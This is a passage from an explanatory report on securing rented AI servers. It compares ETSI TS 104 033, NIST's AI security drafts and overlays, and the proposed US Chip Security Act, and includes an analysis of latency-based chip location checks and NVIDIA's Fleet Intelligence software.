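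| Advisory | The 15 internal connections, which ETSI describes as "not testable" |
| Out of scope | The format of the proof that accompanies a model's bill of materials |

The first row doesn't include remote attestation. ETSI mentions it in annexes that are informative only and in an example of how to achieve secure boot, which names TCG's solutions and the TPM. A data centre could apparently meet every "shall" while running the old but validly signed firmware that worries the X-ray firm, without giving its tenants any way to find out.

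The document's change history records that in March 2026, two months before publication, the committee changed "shall" to "should" throughout the annex that describes the security components, turning its requirements into recommendations. As a result, a buyer can't reject a product for lacking any of these components. The change may have been right for a first edition, because chip makers build the components in different ways and ETSI lets them combine several into one.

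Some clauses are also ambiguous. Under the one on protecting models during processing, the service "shall satisfy the following requirements", but three of the four requirements use "should". The X-ray firm's lawyer could argue that "shall" makes protecting the link to the GPU mandatory, and the data centre's lawyer would reply that the item itself uses "should". The data centre probably has the better argument. The firm can avoid the dispute by specifying in its contract which recommendations are binding.

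The rules on sharing an accelerator are firmer. If two tenants use one GPU, neither may access the other's computing units or memory, or exceed its own quota. ETSI also recommends making it difficult for one tenant to infer that another exists. That is hard to do in software, because a slower response can reveal that somebody else is using the same chip. Hardware isolation, which gives each tenant a fixed portion of the chip, would help, but each portion sits idle when its tenant isn't using it.

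### The model bill of materials

Software suppliers increasingly provide a *bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. ETSI extends the idea to AI models with a *model bill of materials*, which lists details such as the training and test datasets, any pretrained model it started from, the model's structure, and measured properties like accuracy.

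ETSI recommends that a platform offer to protect these lists. The application that trains the model sends the list to the platform, which hashes or signs it with a key that the platform holds and returns a *proof manifest*. An investigator can later use the manifest to confirm that nobody has changed the list.

Suppose the X-ray firm submits a list for version 5 that names three hospitals as the sources of its training images and gives an accuracy of 94%. If the firm had also used images from a fourth hospital without permission, the platform would still sign the incomplete list. The proof shows what the firm declared and that the declaration hasn't been altered, but not that it is true. Laminator, the research system from the previous case, gives stronger evidence because it measures the dataset and runs the test itself inside a TEE.

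The list can also help an attacker. An attacker who learns which public model the firm started from has a starting point for copying the firm's model and can look up the public model's known weaknesses. ETSI therefore suggests dividing the entries into public ones and private ones with strict access control, and advises designers to include only what suits the purpose.

ETSI doesn't define the format of the proof manifest, and acknowledges that the format needs more research and standardisation before model bills of materials can be widely used. Until then, two data centres that both follow TS 104 033 could be unable to read each other's proofs. ETSI bases its outline of the list itself on CycloneDX 1.7, an existing format for software bills of materials. The OpenSSF signing format could provide part of the missing format, since it already specifies how to sign a list of a model's files.

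### Update rules written for consumer devices

TS 104 033 has no AI-specific rules for updates. Instead, ETSI holds AI platforms to the baseline requirements of EN 303 645, its standard for consumer products such as connected cameras. A summary table lists the equivalent or extended AI provision beside each requirement, and the entry for "Keep software updated" is blank.

The entry for updates is blank, and the rest of the document has no requirement for them either. The blank entry alone wouldn't prove much, because the entry for software integrity is also blank, even though ETSI requires secure boot a few pages later.

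The designer is left with a checklist copied from the consumer standard. It has 19 provisions on updates, seven mandatory and 12 recommended, and several apply only if the product supports automatic updates or notifies its user about them. The conditions still refer to "the consumer IoT device". These provisions aren't useless for a server, but an AI cluster raises problems that a doorbell doesn't:

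- A training run may last for weeks, so the operator can't restart a server whenever new firmware arrives.
- The GPU's driver and its firmware may need compatible versions, so their updates have to be coordinated.
- The key broker needs new reference values before each firmware update.

The gap is most serious for the BMC. ETSI recommends that every platform have a "minimal system", a small protected component that can restore the machine after an attack, and suggests using the BMC for this. In ETSI's example, platform users can start the recovery through a web portal. But the Supermicro case showed that an attacker can replace a BMC's firmware when the update check is faulty. A compromised BMC could then restore the machine to a state the attacker chose. A designer who takes ETSI's suggestion should also apply NIST's SP 800-193 to the BMC and keep tenants from reaching the BMC directly through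 the portal.

TS 104 033 doesn't cite SP 800-193. Five of its eight numbered references are to ETSI's own documents, and the other three are to CycloneDX, to an international standard on AI logging, and to the IETF's TLS 1.3. The bibliography adds two ETSI documents on virtualised telephone networks. None of these is a SUIT, TEEP, RATS or GlobalPlatform document, and TCG appears only in the example about secure boot. For several mechanisms, including measured boot and accelerator isolation, TS 104 033 refers the designer to an earlier ETSI report, GR SAI 009.

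This may partly reflect timing, because the SUIT manifest and the TEEP protocol were still drafts in May 2026. But the architectures for both, and for attestation, had been RFCs for years. An annex suggesting specifications for each component would have made TS 104 033 much more useful to anyone building a platform.

### NIST's profile for AI

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader and less technical. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that an organisation's security programme should achieve, to companies that use AI. For each outcome, it proposes separate priorities, from 1 (highest) to 3, for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

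Several of the outcomes concern hardware. For securing AI systems, the proposals are as follows:

| Outcome | Proposed priority | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data in use | 1 | A system that searches by meaning makes it harder to control what it shares |
| Managing physical access | 3 | Standard practices apply |
| Maintaining software | 3 | Standard practices apply, with regular patches to AI frameworks and libraries |
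| Maintaining hardware | 3 | Standard practices apply, with regular testing and updates of accelerators |

The entry gives data in use a high priority, but its advice is about models that reveal too much in their answers. That is a real risk, but the X-ray firm's concern is an operator who reads the weights out of memory, and the entry doesn't mention TEEs or encrypted memory.

Physical access seems to deserve more than the lowest priority on a server that holds valuable weights, since three of the interposer attacks were already public when the draft came out. Megas and colleagues suggest using computer vision to detect tampering with GPU racks, but they present it as an opportunity for AI-enabled defence. A camera system that detected an opened chassis could give an operator a few minutes' warning of a DDRop attack.

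The clearest advice on accelerators is to update their firmware and drivers frequently. It appears under AI-enabled defence, with priority 2, so a company that reads only the column on securing its AI systems would find just the general remark about hardware. The draft's next version should probably put the advice in both places.

Megas and colleagues also tell organisations not to allow "automatic download or execution of code from any system". Read literally, this would rule out most uses of SUIT and TEEP, along with the automatic updates that the consumer standard behind TS 104 033 provides for. The outcome concerns unauthorised software, so they presumably meant unvetted code.

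The entries on data in use, software and hardware refer readers mainly to NIST's SP 800-53 and to general sources on AI security, such as the OWASP guides and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks. They don't cite TCG, the IETF, GlobalPlatform or SP 800-193, so a company that wants to update its accelerators safely has to find the right specification itself.

The December 2025 text of the profile is an "initial preliminary draft", the step before the initial public draft, which NIST planned to release in 2026. NIST held a second workshop on the profile in January to prepare for the next version. On 3 August 2026 NIST published a report on the first workshop, Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026). NIST's record for that report still listed IR 8596 as a draft.

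### Control overlays, developer practices and AI data centres

An *overlay* is a selection of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, adapted to a particular use. NIST is writing overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI systems. The overlays will cover components such as training data and model weights. The X-ray model would come under the predictive AI overlay, the only one with a draft on the project's page.

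That text is an annotated outline from January 2026. NIST (2026) plans to put its contents into two reports, IR 8605 and IR 8605A. NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, so the project is behind schedule. The outline was still the latest text on NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* when NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026.

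The project used to be called COSAiS, for "Securing AI Systems". NIST renamed it in October because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hasn't changed the documents it had already issued, so a buyer may find both names for the same overlays.

SP 800-53 already contains controls for hardware. The Cyber AI Profile's entry on hardware cites SC-49, on hardware-enforced separation, and SC-51, on write-protecting firmware. An overlay that selected SC-51 for GPU servers would require operators to protect the firmware from being overwritten. It wouldn't specify the update format or how to check a signature, because SP 800-53 controls state what an organisation has to achieve, not how to do it.

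SP 800-218A is for model developers. It adds AI practices to NIST's guidance on secure software development, and NIST (2025) intends to map the catalogue's controls to those practices for the developers' overlay. The X-ray firm could use SP 800-218A for its own work, such as protecting its weights during development, but not as a specification for the rented server.

In July 2026 NIST also published a draft closer to TS 104 033. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with the supercomputing centres for which NIST already has security guidance. It was open for comment until 25 September. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft gives a reference architecture and recommends ways to secure access, management, computation and storage. It treats security as the shared responsibility of the operator,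 the tenants and the model's owner, but covers the operator's part in more detail. That emphasis would suit the X-ray firm, which can't install firmware or guard the building itself. The draft is mainly meant to prepare for later guidelines, so it is too early to use it as a contract standard.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* considers the narrower case of a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. It leaves out shared buildings and inference because each additional kind of owner, chip or use multiplies the problems. The X-ray firm rents a server in somebody else's building to run a finished model, so this is one of the harder cases the paper leaves out.

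### How the documents compare on five needs

| Need | TS 104 033 | Cyber AI Profile, draft entries on protection | SP 800-53 controls the overlays could select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | In an example and informative annexes | Data-in-use entry covers leaks through answers | SA-10(3), checking the integrity of hardware components |
| Accelerator isolation | "Shall" between tenants; "should" for doing it in hardware | Cites controls on hardware separation | SC-39(1) and SC-49, hardware separation |
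| Model integrity | "Should" check before inference | Protected backups of validated models | SI-7, integrity of software, firmware and information |
| Provisioning | "Should" support decryption tied to one accelerator; no protocol | Software only from vetted sources | SC-12, managing cryptographic keys |
| Update | Consumer-device rules | Patch AI software; update accelerators' firmware and drivers | SI-2, fixing flaws; SC-51, write-protecting firmware |

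The table omits ETSI's EN 304 223, which covers whole AI systems, as well as SP 800-218A on development practices and SP 800-239 on threat analysis. A platform maker would need one of the documents in the table alongside them.

None of the entries specifies which message to send or which format to use. A company could write "attestation in the form of RFC 9711" or "updates with a SUIT manifest" beside the relevant rows, but those would be its own choices, and its data centre operator might choose differently.

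### Who could make the requirements binding

The ETSI documents, the Cyber AI Profile and the planned overlays are currently voluntary. In the EU, a standard gains legal effect when the European Commission requests it and lists it in the Official Journal as a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows it is then presumed to meet the part of the law that the standard covers. TS 104 033 is a technical specification, which ranks below a full European Standard, so ETSI would probably have to turn it into a European Standard before the Commission could list it.

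EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a full European Standard. It came out in December 2025, after national standards organisations voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. It covers an AI system from design to the end of its life, and TS 104 033 recommends that platforms support it. The standard doesn't appear to be tied to any EU law yet. Estonia's national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is listed with "None" under directives and regulations.

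According to the report of ETSI's announcement, TS 104 033 supports compliance with the EU's AI Act. This is true only in the sense that a secure platform helps a company show that it took security seriously. The specification doesn't give the company the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

It's also unclear whom the requirements would bind. EN 304 223 assigns duties to roles such as the "system operator", and ETSI gives that role to the computing platform. A regulator can't fine a platform, so it would have to decide whether the duty falls on the company that designed the server, the data centre that runs it or the tenant.

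The American route to binding requirements is more direct because the government buys so much computing. Mondaq points out that contractors already have to implement SP 800-53 under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. The overlays select controls from SP 800-53, so an agency could add one to a contract without creating a new scheme. This makes them the most likely of the NIST documents to become binding, although NIST tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they find useful.

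NIST's guidance can also affect companies that sell nothing to the government. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that regulators and plaintiffs may use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. If a hospital sued the X-ray firm after a breach, its lawyers could ask why the firm's supplier hadn't updated the GPUs' firmware as NIST advised. Such lawsuits would put some pressure on suppliers, but only after a breach, and the low priority the profile gives hardware would help the defence.

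The X-ray firm can get more from its own contract, which could require the data centre to follow TS 104 033 and treat the specification's recommendations on model integrity and the link to the GPU as mandatory. The firm would also have to add clauses that ETSI's text doesn't include: attestation that the firm's own verifier can check, a deadline for installing security updates to the host, GPU and BMC firmware, and notice before any update that changes the measurements. A firm that rents one server may not have the bargaining power to get all of this, so a large hospital group or a government buyer would probably have to ask for it first.

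## Laws that would require AI chips to report their location

The X-ray firm wants to know which building its server is in, so that strangers can't open the machine. The US government restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers send them there through other countries, so the government wants to know which country each exported chip is in.

The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The final text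 wasn't public and the Act hadn't yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### What the Act would require, and by when

The wording has become looser since 2025. The table compares the version Cotton introduced, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the text Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). According to Eastland's sources, the final negotiations changed the bill only minimally, so the June text is probably a fair guide to the final wording.

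| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that shows whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after the Act becomes law | 180 days | One year |
| Reports to the Commerce Department | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The rules "may include" a duty to report failed checks |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
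| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement that harms US competitiveness, under certain conditions |

Under the June text, a chip might never have to report its location, because the seller could rely on periodic audits at the customer's site or periodic statements from a US company that all the chips are accounted for. A third option is "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", and the Secretary of Commerce can accept other methods. The Secretary also decides whether the rules should differ by region or company and whether to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

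If the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to give Congress an assessment of the possible mechanisms by late July 2027. Proposed rules would be due by late September 2027 and final rules by the end of that year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to these long deadlines and quotes the March committee version, which required the final rule to include the reporting duty that became optional in June.

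The June text covers AI chips for data centres and excludes ordinary processors and network switches. It doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, so any location check would probably have to use the keys and firmware that chips already have.

Neither version names a technical standard. The stated purpose of the 2025 bill is to have Commerce "issue standards", but the bill doesn't mention a protocol or a standards body. The June text doesn't define a trusted landmark server or set a maximum reply time.

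### How the reply time limits the distance

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes the ping method as timing a signal from the chip to reference servers around the world and back. A secure version would work as follows:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

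No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time gives a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler could use a radio or satellite link, where signals travel at about 300,000 km a second, so a safer limit is 1,500 km.

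The chip also takes time to sign. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, only 6 remain for travel, and the chip is within 600 km of the server. But the server measures only the total time, and its operator can subtract the 4 milliseconds only if they are sure that the chip can't sign faster. A smuggler who got the chip to sign in 1 millisecond would gain 3 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 300 km.

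How much this delay matters depends on how far the server is from the border. The south coast of China's Hainan island is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds rules Hainan out even if the signal travels at the full speed of light. A chip in Malaysia can easily reply in that time. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. A chip that takes 4 milliseconds to sign its reply would fail this test even in the same room as the server.

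A cryptographic technique called *distance bounding* keeps slow signatures out of the timed exchange. The chip commits to a secret random string. The server then times a reply that needs only a very quick calculation with that string, and the chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards. The string has to stay inside the chip, because if the host's software could read it, a computer at the approved site could give the quick replies while the chip was in another country.

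Indirect cable routes and network queues can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer, so a server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. Forwarding the challenge to a distant chip, which worked against the GPU server, fails here because it takes too long. The remaining danger is that a smuggler extracts the chip's signing key and leaves a copy at the approved site.

A fast enough reply can show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one is inconclusive because it might come from a smuggled chip or from a chip in Jakarta with a bad connection.

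### What the existing specifications supply

Much of the exchange is already standard. A GPU has a factory key that identifies it, and it signs a fresh random number whenever it attests. The specifications in the earlier cases don't provide a way to time the exchange.

| Need | Already available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which chip replied | The chip's key and certificate | A remedy if somebody extracts the key |
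| A fresh, signed reply | DMTF's SPDM protocol | A limit on how long the chip may take |
| A measured distance | Nothing in the earlier cases | A timed exchange with a server |
| Trust in the server | Ordinary certificates | Proof of the server's own location |
| A result others can read | The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | A claim for a measured distance limit |

RFC 9711 defines an EAT location claim that contains a latitude and longitude, with optional fields such as altitude, accuracy and the age of the reading. A phone could fill these in from its satellite receiver. A GPU has no such receiver, so it would have to get the coordinates from its host, which is controlled by the operator being checked. The signature would show that the GPU reported a position, but not that anyone had measured it.

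A verifier could put a timing result in an EAT, but the location claim is poorly suited to it, because a result such as "within 1,000 km of a server in Singapore" only places the chip somewhere inside a large circle. A new claim would need to include the server's position, the measured time and the assumed signal speed, so that each relying party could calculate the maximum distance itself.

SPDM also wasn't designed for this. In a GPU server, the driver on the same machine sends the challenge. A landmark server would have to reach the GPU through the host's network card, operating system and driver, and each adds delay.

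### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA began to offer something similar before any law required it. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had built optional software that estimates a chip's location. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the communication delay to NVIDIA's servers. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* expresses doubt that this delay could show more than the country a chip is in. In most places, export control needs only the country.

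Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that customers install to monitor their GPUs' health, power use and location. It can't switch a GPU off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thinks it is unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator can decline to install it.

NVIDIA has since made it harder to decline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026, cloud companies in the region had to join if they wanted official NVIDIA partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs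 and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites but hasn't disclosed any penalties.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA hasn't said when the rule takes effect or exactly how it will check locations during US government audits. The software works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The X-ray firm's H100s, which are Hopper chips, would therefore report their location with weaker proof.

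It is also unclear whether NVIDIA's server or the program on the customer's server measures the network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays The Register, the program collects the delay along with temperature and power readings, and the GPU's built-in certificate signs the whole package. If the program measures the delay, a dishonest customer could feed it a false number, which the GPU would sign. The distance limit is reliable only if NVIDIA's server measures the delay and the GPU signs a fresh challenge. The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that the software is widely used, but not how often it would detect a moved chip.

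### The case for the Act and the case against

Supporters point to criminal cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites charges in March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder was the decisive trigger for the committee's vote. El Español reports that in October, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of GPU servers with papers for Malaysia and Singapore. A location check would have been useful in a case like that, because it would have shown that the chips were not in the countries listed on the papers.

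In October, NVIDIA said the chip diversion that authorities and the press had uncovered was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't confirm his account. "Untested" is a better objection than "infeasible", which is hard to defend even without Foster's account because NVIDIA now requires its own customers to use location software.

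The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The risk depends heavily on the design. A GPU that already signs challenges for attestation adds little risk by signing one more. A program that runs constantly on every server and reports to a central service is a bigger target, and so is a government list of every exported chip's location.

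Some evidence supports the worry about trust abroad. Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company's security chief replied with a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware". Buyers in friendly countries might also hesitate to buy chips that report their location to a US company or agency.

The June text neither directs Commerce to require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely nor forbids one. The 2025 bill would have had Commerce study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Critics therefore have some reason to expect location checks to lead to remote control, although Congress would have to pass another law to require it.

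Location checks also fail to catch chips in a permitted country that serve a restricted customer. GPUs in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass every check. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this remote access. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. Enforcing it depends on knowing who the data centre's tenants are, and that can't be determined from a chip's location.

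### What a specification would have to settle

The required accuracy should vary by place, since a single limit of 1,000 km would be adequate for Singapore but useless for Hanoi. A specification could instead require a check of whether any prohibited country lies within the circle of the chip's possible locations, with the number and position of the servers chosen to make that check possible. It would also need a maximum signing time for each chip model, tested by someone independent of the chip's supplier.

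Who runs the servers affects both trust and cost. NVIDIA's own servers are the quickest option, but NVIDIA would then be checking its own sales. A government agency would have less of a conflict of interest, but foreign customers would trust it less. More people might accept independent operators in several countries, but those operators would have to prove where their servers are, because a landmark server secretly moved to China would make smuggled chips look compliant.

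Repeated measurements could reveal how a company moves its equipment, so to protect privacy the server could report only "passed" or "failed" for each chip and delete the measured times. That would conflict with the government record of every chip's location that the June text allows as an option. The June text also requires Commerce to work out how the rules apply in countries with data-privacy and data-localisation laws.

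Chips that go offline are the hardest problem, because a smuggler would never connect a stolen chip to a landmark server. Missing reports would then be the main sign of smuggling, but they have many innocent causes, such as a broken GPU, a spare in storage or a cluster that its owner keeps off the internet for security. If 1% of 100,000 chips stopped reporting in a month, someone would have to account for 1,000 chips. The June text allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before a report is due, but does not define the term.

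Inspectors would have to look in person for chips that don't report their location. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise visits, so a company could prepare for them. A related bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate has passed the bill, and it now needs a vote in the House.
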